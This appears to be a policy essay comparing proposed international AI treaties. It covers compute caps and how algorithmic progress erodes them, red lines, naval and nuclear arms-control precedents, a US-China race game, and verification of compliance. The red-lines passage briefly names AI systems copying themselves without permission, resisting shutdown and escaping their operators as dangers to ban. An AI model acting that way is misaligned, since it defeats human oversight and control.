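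| TAISC | 10²³ and 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Only a joint international laboratory may train above 10²³; nobody may above 2.5 × 10²⁵ | The member states, through shared institutions |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | One threshold, with no figure yet | Audits of the model and its developer; a pause if the risk is unacceptable | National AI safety institutes |
| Plan A | Zero at first, since all new training stops | Negotiated limits after the pause | Each government for its own companies, with the others checking |

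Among proposals for international agreements that give a compute figure, the threshold for regulation ranges from 10²¹ FLOP, roughly what OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019, to 10²⁵ FLOP, which the campaign group PauseAI suggests. At the low end, many university laboratories would need to follow rules written for the leading companies, because a single H100 would reach 10²¹ FLOP in about 12 days on the same assumptions as before. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, but crossing it only brings extra duties.

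Two drafts with the same compute cap can forbid very different things. MIRI's draft and Miotti's both set the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, but Miotti's bans possessing and using models above it as well as developing them. Read literally, that would take GPT-4 and its successors out of service. This would address dangerous models that already exist, but hundreds of millions of people would lose a tool they use, and nobody could recall the copies that developers have published.

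The unit also needs a careful definition. Miotti's draft defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do most training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers because it is faster. A company could argue that its huge training run used almost no FLOP under this definition. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by counting either all the operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

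The drafts also disagree about whether anyone should be exempt. TAISC would let a joint laboratory train models that its member states are forbidden to train. Governments could then study powerful AI together, which would remove some of the pressure to race because none would have to worry that another was doing so alone. But as *International treaty for global compute caps* points out, the reason for a cap is that nobody knows how to build such systems safely, and an international laboratory wouldn't know either. Scholefield and colleagues propose no exemption either.

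The Conditional AI Safety Treaty leaves its threshold to the safety institutes, which makes it easier to sign but postpones the hardest part of the negotiation. If the American institute thought a model was safe and the Chinese one did not, it isn't clear whose judgment would count. Plan A has a similar gap. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that the plan has no single global regulator. *AI 2040*, a critical essay that shares the scenario's title, objects that the deal explains in detail how to make computing visible but includes no procedure for making decisions. According to Antoine Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*, the plan does limit how fast countries add computing power and robots, and auctions permits for them. The two governments would still have to agree on the limit.

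MIRI's draft is clear about who decides but vague about when the ban should end. It suggests conditions such as a safety field with years of proven success and a consensus that its methods work. In *New report*, an online discussion of the draft, one participant responds to the complaint that it has no exit plan by arguing that Plan A doesn't really have one either. On this view, the governing body could judge for itself once developers produce convincing evidence of safety. That is reasonable up to a point, but under MIRI's version of the council, either country could keep the ban in force forever by refusing to accept the evidence.

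### How quickly a compute cap loosens

A cap on training compute gets weaker over time because researchers keep finding ways to do more with less. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which is 20 times the 10²⁴ cap. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a constant factor each year, the time until a capped run can match GPT-4 is:

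years = log(20) / log(yearly factor)

With a factor of three, the answer is about 2.7 years. With a factor of six, it is about 1.7.

The threefold rate in the MIRI draft comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024). The paper used more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. The 95 percent confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, so a capped run could take anywhere from under two years to about five to catch up.

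The sixfold rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which combines many tests into one scale of capability. It measures performance on those tests, whereas the earlier study measured how well models predict text. The sixfold estimate also has a wide margin of error.

Both rates may be misleading if training runs are capped. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the measured improvement came from methods that help large training runs far more than small ones. If so, a cap that keeps runs small would also slow the algorithmic progress that erodes it. A ban on research might slow that progress further. But progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues note that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven. That is nearly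 two years of average progress from a single paper by eight Google researchers.

OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 in 2022, so on either central estimate a training run at the cap could already match it. DeepSeek's V3 supports this, since it did better than the original GPT-4 on most standard tests with about a seventh of the compute. More powerful models would take longer to reach. A model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods would fit under the cap after about 6.3 years at the threefold rate or 3.9 years at the sixfold rate.

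To keep the strongest permitted model at the same level, the parties would have to keep cutting the cap.

| Years after the agreement starts | Cap if compute needs fall threefold a year | Cap if they fall sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²² |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²¹ |

At the sixfold rate, the cap would fall below MIRI's 10²² reporting threshold within three years, so the parties would be banning runs that nobody now has to report. The limit on hidden chips would also have to shrink. At the threefold rate, it would fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year and less than one after three. Governments would then have to monitor powerful home computers, which the draft calls morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. The draft gives this as its main reason for restricting research, though it also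 expresses dislike for the idea.

How often the parties must cut the cap depends on how much slack they will tolerate. To keep capped runs from becoming more than twice as effective as intended, they have to halve the cap about every eight months at the threefold rate and every four and a half months at the sixfold rate. The yearly conference in Miotti's draft would be too infrequent at either rate. Scholefield and colleagues cite two compute-policy researchers, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months.

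Under MIRI's draft, the Director-General can cut the cap at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both the United States and China approve it. According to the draft, requiring consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. It does protect the written number, but if methods keep improving, an unchanged number becomes a looser limit, and either government can cause this by refusing to approve a cut.

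A negotiator could reverse this default by writing a schedule into the agreement that lowers the cap by a fixed factor every six months unless both governments agree to hold it. The Montreal Protocol used a similar timetable to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The schedule would sometimes be too strict, since nobody knows the true rate. But a cap that is too strict would be easier to correct than one that is too loose, because the parties can raise a cap in a day but can't withdraw a model that someone has already copied.

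### Limits on capabilities and conduct

A cap on compute forbids some harmless training and permits some dangerous training. Forbidding the danger itself would be simpler in principle. The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced one such proposal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, at the UN in September 2025. It called on governments to reach an international agreement on clear red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026.

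The call left governments to choose the limits but suggested several, which overlap with those that Chinese and Western scientists drew up in Beijing in 2024. Some limit conduct, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons or using it for mass surveillance. Others limit what a system can do, such as copy itself without permission or keep operating when people try to shut it down. The two kinds need very different checks.

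Limits on conduct are easier to agree on, because a state gives up only a use it may not want anyway. Biden and Xi accepted one in Lima when they said humans should control nuclear decisions. But a government usually learns of a violation only after it happens, and a ban on uses does little about systems that escape their operators.

Limits on capability address the danger more directly, but they depend on tests that are still unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues point out that small changes to a question can greatly change a model's score, and that nobody can list every harmful ability in advance. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that can't answer basic biology questions probably can't help a terrorist, but one that can answer them isn't necessarily dangerous. Even a failed test can wrongly suggest that a model is safe, because new ways of prompting it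 can bring out abilities that testers missed.

Proposals also differ on who should bear the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that governments will need to show that a model is dangerous before they can stop it, so he recommends tests that would convince the public, such as a trial of whether AI helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil would make the developer prove that its model is safe. This choice may matter more for a treaty than the wording of the red line, because a government that has to prove danger could not stop a model when test results are unclear, and most results currently are.

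Another problem with limiting capabilities is that developers can test a model only once they have trained at least part of it, and by then someone could steal it. MIRI's proposal describes capability limits as preferable but limits compute instead, because a developer can estimate compute before a run begins. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty combines compute thresholds with capability tests. It uses compute to identify the models that need examination, and tests during training to decide whether training may continue. This seems the most sensible arrangement if governments want to allow some frontier development. If they want to stop it, the tests add little except a way to check that the compute cap is low enough.

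As of early December 2026, a few weeks before the call's deadline, governments have no agreement on red lines. The closest they have come is a non-binding declaration by 22 countries in September that AI must stay under human control. In Bridgetown, Guterres asked for work on a risk management framework, but it would be voluntary and would come after the deadline. Fifteen months was a short time to reach a binding agreement with enforcement. The call probably made this harder by offering a list of examples and no treaty text, because a government could support it without saying which system it would give up.

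Some items on the list may still succeed separately. A rule on nuclear decisions needs the agreement of only a few states, and some of the other items concern weapons that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already bans. A ban on systems that can improve themselves would be much harder, because leading developers are trying to automate AI research and see it as a commercial advantage.

### What the Washington Naval Treaty left unlimited

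Any limit gives rivals a reason to compete over whatever it doesn't cover. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the total tonnage of their battleships and battlecruisers. They also limited new ships of these types to 35,000 tons each and agreed to build almost none for ten years. The parties had to scrap dozens of large warships, so Scher and colleagues cite the treaty as a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have.

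The treaty also limited each cruiser, a smaller type of warship, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it didn't limit how many cruisers a country could build. Few cruisers of that size existed in 1922, but all five navies were soon building them up to the limit, so the maximum became the standard design. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed because Britain and the United States couldn't agree on cruisers. In 1930 they and Japan limited cruiser numbers in a new treaty. Japan then built cruisers with smaller guns, as the rules allowed, but designed them so that it could fit 8-inch guns later, which it did at the end of the decade.

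The effect on aircraft carriers was even less expected. The treaty allowed the parties far more carrier tonnage than they had, and let them convert some of the large hulls they would otherwise have scrapped. Japan turned two of these into the carriers Akagi and Kaga, which took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. The negotiators had restricted the ships that admirals valued most at the time and left more room for carriers, which would replace them.

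The treaty still ended an expensive race in battleships for more than a decade, and without it the navies might have built both the battleships and the cruisers. But their response to it suggests that a training cap would lead developers to build the best model they could with just under 10²⁴ FLOP, and to spend the money they saved on anything the cap didn't count.

Some of those alternatives are easy to foresee. A developer could use far more than 10²⁴ FLOP to have an existing model write high-quality training material, then train a new model on it within the limit. The MIRI draft doesn't appear to count generating that material as training, although its list of approved techniques could exclude the method. A company could also run thousands of small experiments to find a better algorithm. A data center with 100,000 H100s could finish about 6,000 runs just below the reporting threshold every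 week. The research restrictions would forbid these experiments, but an inspector would have to recognize their purpose.

The largest gap is the use of models that already exist. A model often gives better answers when it has more computing power to work through a problem, and developers can connect many copies into teams of agents. The MIRI draft deliberately allows this, and its definition of restricted training methods excludes techniques such as prompting that leave the model's parameters unchanged. It said in August 2025 that existing models didn't seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, but that once models are that capable, an agreement would have to control how people use them as well as how they train them. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 makes it harder to argue that only future models need limits.

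Plan A's limit on new computing power would cover running models as well as training them, leaving fewer ways around it. But it would also restrict hospitals and banks that use AI for ordinary work, and many more companies would resist it. A narrower cap on training is easier to negotiate, but the parties would need to extend it as soon as competition moved elsewhere. Naval powers took eight years to extend their limits to the number of cruisers. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, it would fall more than 6,000-fold in that time.

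## Getting the United States, China and other states to join

The 1922 naval limits needed only five signatures, because five countries owned nearly all the world's modern battleships. A cap on frontier training could start with two countries, since the United States and China have about 90% of the world's AI computing capacity. If either stayed out, the cap would mainly hold back the other.

### Which states have to be in

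After the United States and China, the regime would need Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea to join. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the most advanced AI chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest layers, and two South Korean firms supply most of the fast memory they use. If one of the three stayed out, its companies could supply a country that had left the agreement.

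Including Taiwan poses a special problem because Beijing regards the island as part of China and would not sign a treaty beside it as an equal. Nuclear inspections offer a way around this. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Taiwan's facilities under an arrangement that includes the United States, although Taiwan is not a member of the agency.

Countries that could host large data centers for foreign developers, such as the Gulf states and Malaysia, would become more important to include as the cap got stricter. Most others could join later because few of them could exceed the cap soon, though their signatures would make the regime more legitimate.

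### A race between two states

A simple game shows why two governments that both fear a catastrophe might still race toward it. Each chooses either to race or to hold back. The payoffs are made up, but the reasoning doesn't depend much on the exact figures. If both hold back, each gets 4. A state that races alone and wins gets 10, and the one left behind gets −5. If both race and nothing goes wrong, each gets 2. If anyone races, there is a chance r of a catastrophe that costs each of them 100. A state's average payoffs are then:

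| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 4 | −5(1 − r) − 100r |
| It races | 10(1 − r) − 100r | 2(1 − r) − 100r |

If a government expects its rival to hold back, racing gives it 10 − 110r, which is more than the 4 it gets from holding back as long as r is below 6/110, or about 5.5 percent. If it expects its rival to race, racing is better unless catastrophe is certain, because the catastrophe can happen either way and by racing the government at least avoids being left behind.

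Below 5.5 percent, each government prefers to race no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to hold back doesn't solve it, because each side gains by breaking its promise, so an agreement has to remove the gain from cheating.

Above 5.5 percent, each would hold back if it were sure of the other. At a risk of 10 percent, a government gets 4 from mutual restraint and −1 from racing alone. But if its rival races, it gets −14.5 by holding back and −8.2 by racing, so it still races if it expects the other to. It holds back only if it thinks the probability that the other will do so is greater than:

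(7 − 7r) / (1 + 103r)

The trust a government needs falls as the danger it sees (r) rises, from 92 percent when r is 6 percent to 56 percent when r is 10 percent and 26 percent when r is 20 percent. In this range, an agreement mostly has to reassure each side, which depends on whether each could detect the other's cheating.

The game assumes that a second racer adds no danger, which may be wrong. If each racer brings its own separate chance r of a catastrophe, joining a race adds to the danger, and a government would hold back when r is above about 6.9 percent, even if its rival raced. That threshold rises to about 51 percent for a government that rates being left behind at −50 instead of −5, so fear of the rival can matter as much as fear of the technology.

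### Unequal leads, differing beliefs and companies

The two states in the game are equals. Suppose instead that one is ahead, so that an open race without a catastrophe would give it 8 and its rival −3. If r is below about 3.7 percent, the leader prefers the open race even to a perfectly enforced treaty. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a similar position after the Shenzhen summit, arguing, according to The Straits Times, that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

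China is behind in chips but may not expect to stay behind. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest in AI talks to fear that Beijing was gaining the advantage. They also expect chip restrictions to push Chinese firms toward self-sufficiency. If both governments expect better terms later, neither will hurry to sign.

The players may also disagree about r, the chance of catastrophe if somebody races. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, sees a more than 10 percent chance that AI will kill the human race by the end of the decade. This is one person's estimate, and it isn't quite the same as r. Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’* reports that Trump, by contrast, told the UN that the people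 who now predict an AI disaster once predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years.

If Washington put the risk at 1 percent and Beijing put it at 10 percent, Washington would race whatever Beijing did. Beijing would prefer mutual restraint but, expecting this, would race too. One skeptical government is enough to prevent an agreement, so evidence that changes its estimate might achieve more than concessions from the other side.

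Companies complicate the game further. A company that wins keeps much of the profit, while most of the harm from an accident falls on other people. A company that slows down alone loses customers to rivals at home and in China. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) concludes that self-regulation isn't enough when the reward for taking a risk outweighs the disapproval it attracts. Companies also advise their governments on how large the risk is, so a state's estimate of r depends partly on theirs.

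### What governments and companies say they want

The White House opposes international limits on AI. In his UN speech on 22 September, Trump said the United States would only encourage AI and would watch it through the Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech* reports that he had posted "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" on social media the day before. At the Shenzhen summit in November, he still opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, though he conceded that it had "some bad elements", VOA reports.

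Trump's administration accepts some cooperation, including the exchange of testing methods with China that Bessent has described. Trump may mainly dislike UN institutions and be willing to consider a limit he had negotiated with Xi himself. But "anything to control or stifle" would cover such a limit too, and nothing he has said publicly suggests that he wants one.

China supports international governance but hasn't proposed a limit on how capable AI may become. At a conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi said AI should be a symphony of international cooperation and not one country's solo performance, according to China Today's *From solo to symphony* (2026). China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, promised to consult other countries through the UN on major questions of AI governance, China Daily (2026) reports.

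A position paper that China submitted to UN talks on cybersecurity that month is more specific. According to Global Times' *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (2026), China wants every country to be free to choose its own path in AI, with no technological monopolies or exclusive arrangements. It also wants a global standard for testing the cybersecurity risks of large models. The demand for free choice is hard to reconcile with a cap imposed by others and suggests that Beijing would refuse any deal that made the American lead permanent. The testing standard is more promising, because a limit on dangerous cyber abilities would need one.

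Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI all called for slower development in September. Amodei also suggested that companies give independent evaluators the kind of access their employees have, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. When Amodei, Altman and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council, they asked for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents, Aguirre reports. Those requests are much weaker than a binding cap. The three who called for slower development all run American companies, so if only their companies slowed down, the United States would be slowing down alone.

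Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned in an essay on 22 November that humanity could lose control of superintelligence, but VOA's account of the essay includes no request for a coordinated slowdown. Wang wanted researchers to leave the "default path" and build technology that gives people more autonomy. The Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, so the White House position isn't the only one in Washington.

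The clearest call for an international agency came from the leaders who joined Finland and Norway on 21 September. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

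The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) overstates the call by describing it as a demand for binding safety measures. The leaders used the word "explore", which commits nobody, and didn't specify what states would do after the agency convened them. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed at the launch. More leaders joined later, and PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) mentions more than 30 who had endorsed an international AI agency by late October, presumably through the same call.

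### The objection that a treaty would bind only the compliant

In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that the United States should talk to other countries about AI safety but accept no binding limits. They expect governments to cheat whenever their security or prosperity is at stake, and they think agreements "will never bind illiberal nations". In their view, American courts would make American companies comply while China caught up or moved ahead.

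They also doubt that anyone could check compliance. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and bulky equipment, whereas the cost of training a given AI model keeps falling. Inspectors would need deep access to models, data and code, and McBride and Thierer note that companies had refused to give even friendly safety institutes early access. They also ask who would decide what "safe" means when people disagree even within one country, and whether a global limit on AI might restrict speech that the US Constitution protects.

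Some of this is now out of date. By the end of 2024 the American and British institutes had tested leading models before release, and Amodei now invites evaluators in. McBride and Thierer also cited research suggesting that AI was unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats. That claim is harder to maintain after the attack on Hugging Face and the warnings scientists gave in London. Their doubt about access still matters, because a company that admits an evaluator it chose may refuse a Chinese inspector.

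Arms control with the Soviet Union is a fair test of whether an illiberal state will comply with an agreement, and the record is mixed. The Soviet government joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections, and secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history. But its 1987 treaty with the United States on intermediate-range missiles had strict inspections, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles in four years. That treaty worked for about two decades but eventually failed after the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile.

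Supporters of a treaty also answer that nobody knows what Washington or Beijing would accept, because nobody has negotiated a limit with them. Countries begin trade talks by agreeing on a broad aim and protecting certain industries, and they learn what the other side will give up only when they exchange offers. China might refuse a cap offered alone but accept one that came with access to chips. Soviet leaders rejected foreign inspectors for decades and then accepted them in 1987.

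This reply shows that a state can reverse a public refusal, but not that an acceptable deal exists. The Soviet position changed because Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and wanted to spend less on weapons. Negotiations can also produce very little when the parties don't share an aim. States started work on a pandemic treaty in 2021 with many different aims, and the agreement they adopted in 2025 leaves each government in charge of its own health policy. For talks on a cap, Washington and Beijing would first have to agree that the danger is real, a condition the race game also requires.

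### Whether great powers give up weapons that have no substitute

Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Most well-known cases fit this pattern. When President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The countries that banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967 could already deliver them by missile. Countries that stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere continued testing them underground. After the 1987 missile treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union kept similar weapons on ships and aircraft.

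The hardest case for them is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses to a few sites and agreed not to develop versions based at sea, in the air or in space. Nothing else could shield a city from a missile. But the defenses of the time worked badly, so the technology was arguably not powerful, and each side could rely on the threat of retaliation instead. The United States withdrew in 2002, after it decided it wanted wider defenses.

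The claim fits these cases, though partly because it is so flexible that one can nearly always find something a state kept and call it a substitute. The sample is also small, since few technologies are powerful enough to count.

It isn't obvious how the claim applies to AI. A cap on new training would leave armies with every existing model, and these could do much of what a stronger one would. The weapons in these cases also generally did what their owners wanted, whereas the fear about superintelligence is that nobody could control it. A leader who shared that fear would be giving up a danger rather than an advantage. Nixon's advisers had similar doubts about biological weapons, which they considered unreliable on the battlefield and feared poorer countries would copy. But a leader who thinks superintelligence can be controlled has no precedent for giving it up.

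Emery-Xu and colleagues say four arrangements could work for military AI: non-proliferation with rules on use, intrusive monitoring, a single international body that controls the most advanced AI, and domination by one state. They conclude that it is too soon to know which of the first three is most feasible. In nuclear diplomacy, an attempt at international control failed and a non-proliferation treaty largely succeeded.

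### The Baruch Plan and the order of concessions

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN's atomic energy commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, beginning with uranium mines, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up after the system was working.

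Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban the bomb, destroy their stocks within three months of the ban taking effect, and set up controls afterward. The veto would stay. Each plan would have made the other side take the larger risk first. The Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own program under Baruch's plan while the Americans still had the bomb. Gromyko's plan would have required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check whether Soviet scientists were building one.

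At the end of the year, ten of the commission's twelve members approved the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan was never adopted, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Stalin might have refused any plan, since he had already ordered a crash program, but the order of steps in this one gave him a good reason to refuse it.

AI negotiators would face a similar problem with chips. An agreement that froze each country's stock would leave the United States with about five times China's computing capacity, and China would probably see that as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. An agreement that required equal totals would make the United States give up about four fifths of its capacity. A cap on the size of training runs would avoid this dispute because the same limit would apply to both countries, although the one with more chips could still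 exceed it faster if it abandoned the agreement.

A pause in AI training is easier to reverse than atomic disarmament, so the United States and China could both start pausing on the same day. They could then match each other's further steps, such as declaring data centers and admitting inspectors, and keep each step small enough that neither would lose much if the other failed to take it.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and payment for unequal duties

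The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, treats its parties unequally. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 could keep their weapons. The other parties had to promise never to acquire any and to accept inspections. In return they got the right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate toward disarmament in good faith. More than 190 states have joined. India, Israel and Pakistan never did and now have nuclear weapons, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

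Some states had reasons to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty beyond the bargain it contained. West Germany and Japan could forgo nuclear weapons partly because the United States had promised to defend them. Many other members didn't want nuclear weapons, so they gave up little by joining. The five recognized nuclear states were slower to keep their side of the bargain, which was to pursue disarmament. The world had about 40,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty opened for signature in 1968 and about 70,000 by 1986, and non-nuclear states have long complained about this.

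States without frontier developers would probably accept a similar deal on AI if they got something useful in return. The leaders behind the Finnish and Norwegian call insisted that oversight must not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits, so they already know what they would ask for. Giving them chips would be risky, because recipients could misuse them. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Access to finished models over the internet would be safer, because the supplier could cut it off.

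The treaty is a poor model for stopping the race itself, since it let the leading powers continue their own. But payment can help there too. In the unequal version of the game, with almost no risk of catastrophe, signing lowers the leader's payoff from 8 to 4 and raises its rival's from −3 to 4. If the rival paid the leader 5, both would be better off than in a race.

China might offer tariff cuts, farm purchases or access to its market in exchange for the limit, and the two governments already discuss all three. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the consultant George Chen says farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chips and could help build trust. Such concessions are easy to stop, so they would have to continue for as long as the limit did.

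### The Montreal Protocol and the use of trade

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 solved a different problem, which was that some countries hoped to stay out and benefit from the others' restraint. Its parties agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and to stop buying them from countries outside the treaty. They also agreed to later stop selling the chemicals to those countries and ban some products that contained them. An outsider could avoid these measures by proving that it followed the rules anyway.

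As more countries joined the Montreal Protocol, those outside it stood to lose access to a larger market, so staying out became more expensive. Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that this threat of trade restrictions was central to the treaty's success, and so effective that the parties hardly needed to carry it out. Developing countries also got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to cover their added costs. China and India joined soon after the parties agreed on the fund, and eventually every UN member did.

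The Montreal Protocol had advantages that an AI treaty would lack. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, and some came to favor the phase-out. The United States, the largest producer, wanted the treaty and supported the trade measures. For AI, the countries most willing to use such measures mostly don't build frontier models.

### Market access as leverage for middle powers

According to PYMNTS, Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that middle powers such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union admit AI companies to their combined markets only after mandatory tests and independent audits. These countries would also share testing facilities and incident reports, and agree on red lines in time for the Geneva summit in June 2027. Together their economies are about as large as that of the United States, so a company would lose a lot by leaving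 these markets.

Market access can probably secure testing and incident reports from AI companies, but not a strict cap on training, because a company will leave a market if complying would cost it more than leaving. For example, a developer that earns a quarter of its revenue in these countries would accept tests and audits that cost 3 percent of its total revenue, but would leave if a training cap would cost it half of its future revenue.

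If AI companies left a market to avoid the condition, the country that imposed it would also be hurt. McBride and Thierer point out that AI companies have withheld models from European consumers because of EU rules, and a hospital or bank that depended on a model would press its government to back down. Published models are another gap, because people can download them anywhere. But a government could still forbid businesses to use them.

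The United States can put pressure on these countries in return. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the American rule announced on 16 November requires licenses to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. The rule is aimed at Chinese firms, but Washington could easily use one like it to delay another country's data centers. *China says nations free to choose AI models* (Sajid, 2026) mentions reports that Washington planned to warn countries that had signed its "AI Opportunity Statement" against joining initiatives with incompatible requirements. Beijing replied that countries should be free to choose their partners.

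Some middle powers are trying to work with both sides. Kazakhstan's president signed the Finnish and Norwegian call two months after his deputy prime minister signed the founding agreement of China's new AI organization (EIN Presswire, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Such countries could help bring the two sides together, but they would be reluctant to join a boycott of either.

A few middle powers also control supplies that the leading AI countries need. The Netherlands could refuse to sell ASML's chip-making machines to any country outside an agreement, which would be the closest equivalent to the Montreal Protocol's trade measures. China already can't buy ASML's most advanced machines, so the threat would mostly affect the United States and Taiwan, which makes chips for American companies. But the Dutch government depends on the United States for its defense, and ASML depends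 on American parts.

Middle powers would do better to start with a condition that they can keep enforcing under pressure and that companies can meet. One such condition would be a common safety test, run by shared institutes and required by a group that includes the European Union, Japan and India. If American and Chinese developers both had to pass it, their governments would have less reason to fear that safety testing gave the other side an advantage. Japan and India had not signed even the September call at its launch, so the other members would first have to persuade them to join.

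## Checking that the parties comply

If the United States and China began a pause on the same day, each would want to know whether the other had stopped. Verification should discourage cheating by making it likely that the other side will find out.

### How good detection has to be

Suppose a state gets c if it complies and g if it cheats without anyone noticing, and loses l if the others catch it in time. If the chance of detection is p, cheating brings it (1 − p)g − pl on average. Complying is at least as good when:

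p ≥ (g − c) / (g + l)

With the race game's payoffs of 4 for mutual restraint and 10 for racing alone, and with the loss l set at 2, the chance of detection has to be at least 50 percent. If a government thinks a secret lead in AI is worth 100 instead of 10, the figure rises to 94 percent. A heavier loss lowers it again, to 64 percent if l is 50.

Detection is useful only if it comes in time, so inspections have to be frequent. An inspector who visited on one random day a year would have about a one in four chance of arriving during a three-month training run.

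Several checks that each miss many violations can together catch most of them. If three independent checks each have a 60 percent chance of catching a violation, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 percent, so the chance of detection is 93.6 percent. But if there is a 10 percent chance that one cause, such as a security service that controls the staff and the records, defeats all three, the chance of detection falls to about 84 percent. Adding more checks with the same weakness could not raise it above 90 percent.

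Checks also have to cover every route to a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into four questions: whether the declared computing work happened as described, whether it followed the rules, whether the declared chips are doing anything else, and whether anyone has undeclared chips. A careful cheater will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection, so a regime that would catch 95 percent of violations in known data centers but only 40 percent in hidden ones would catch that cheater about 40 percent of the time.

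One proposal combines six largely independent layers of checks. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like electric current. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and intelligence gathering by individual countries. In principle, each layer would help answer all four questions, but the technical ones still need a lot of research.

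*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars on evasion, and suggests that verification should aim to make a prohibited run take more than 100 times as long. A run that would normally take 17 days would then take more than four and a half years. Nobody has measured how well any full set of checks would work against such a state, so the percentages above are targets.

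### Declaring and counting the chips

Each party would first declare its data centers, the AI chips in them and who owns the chips. Inspectors would then visit, count the chips and install cameras to check that no chips are removed. Scher and Thiergart think states could set up a register of chips in under a year. The technology is ordinary, and the difficulty is getting governments to let the inspectors in.

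Inspectors could check a random sample of the declared chips instead of every one. If 1 percent were missing, a sample of 300 would include at least one missing chip about 95 percent of the time, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. This holds for a data center with 10,000 chips or 100,000. If only ten of 100,000 chips were missing, the sample would probably include none of them, but ten chips would matter little under most of the proposed limits.

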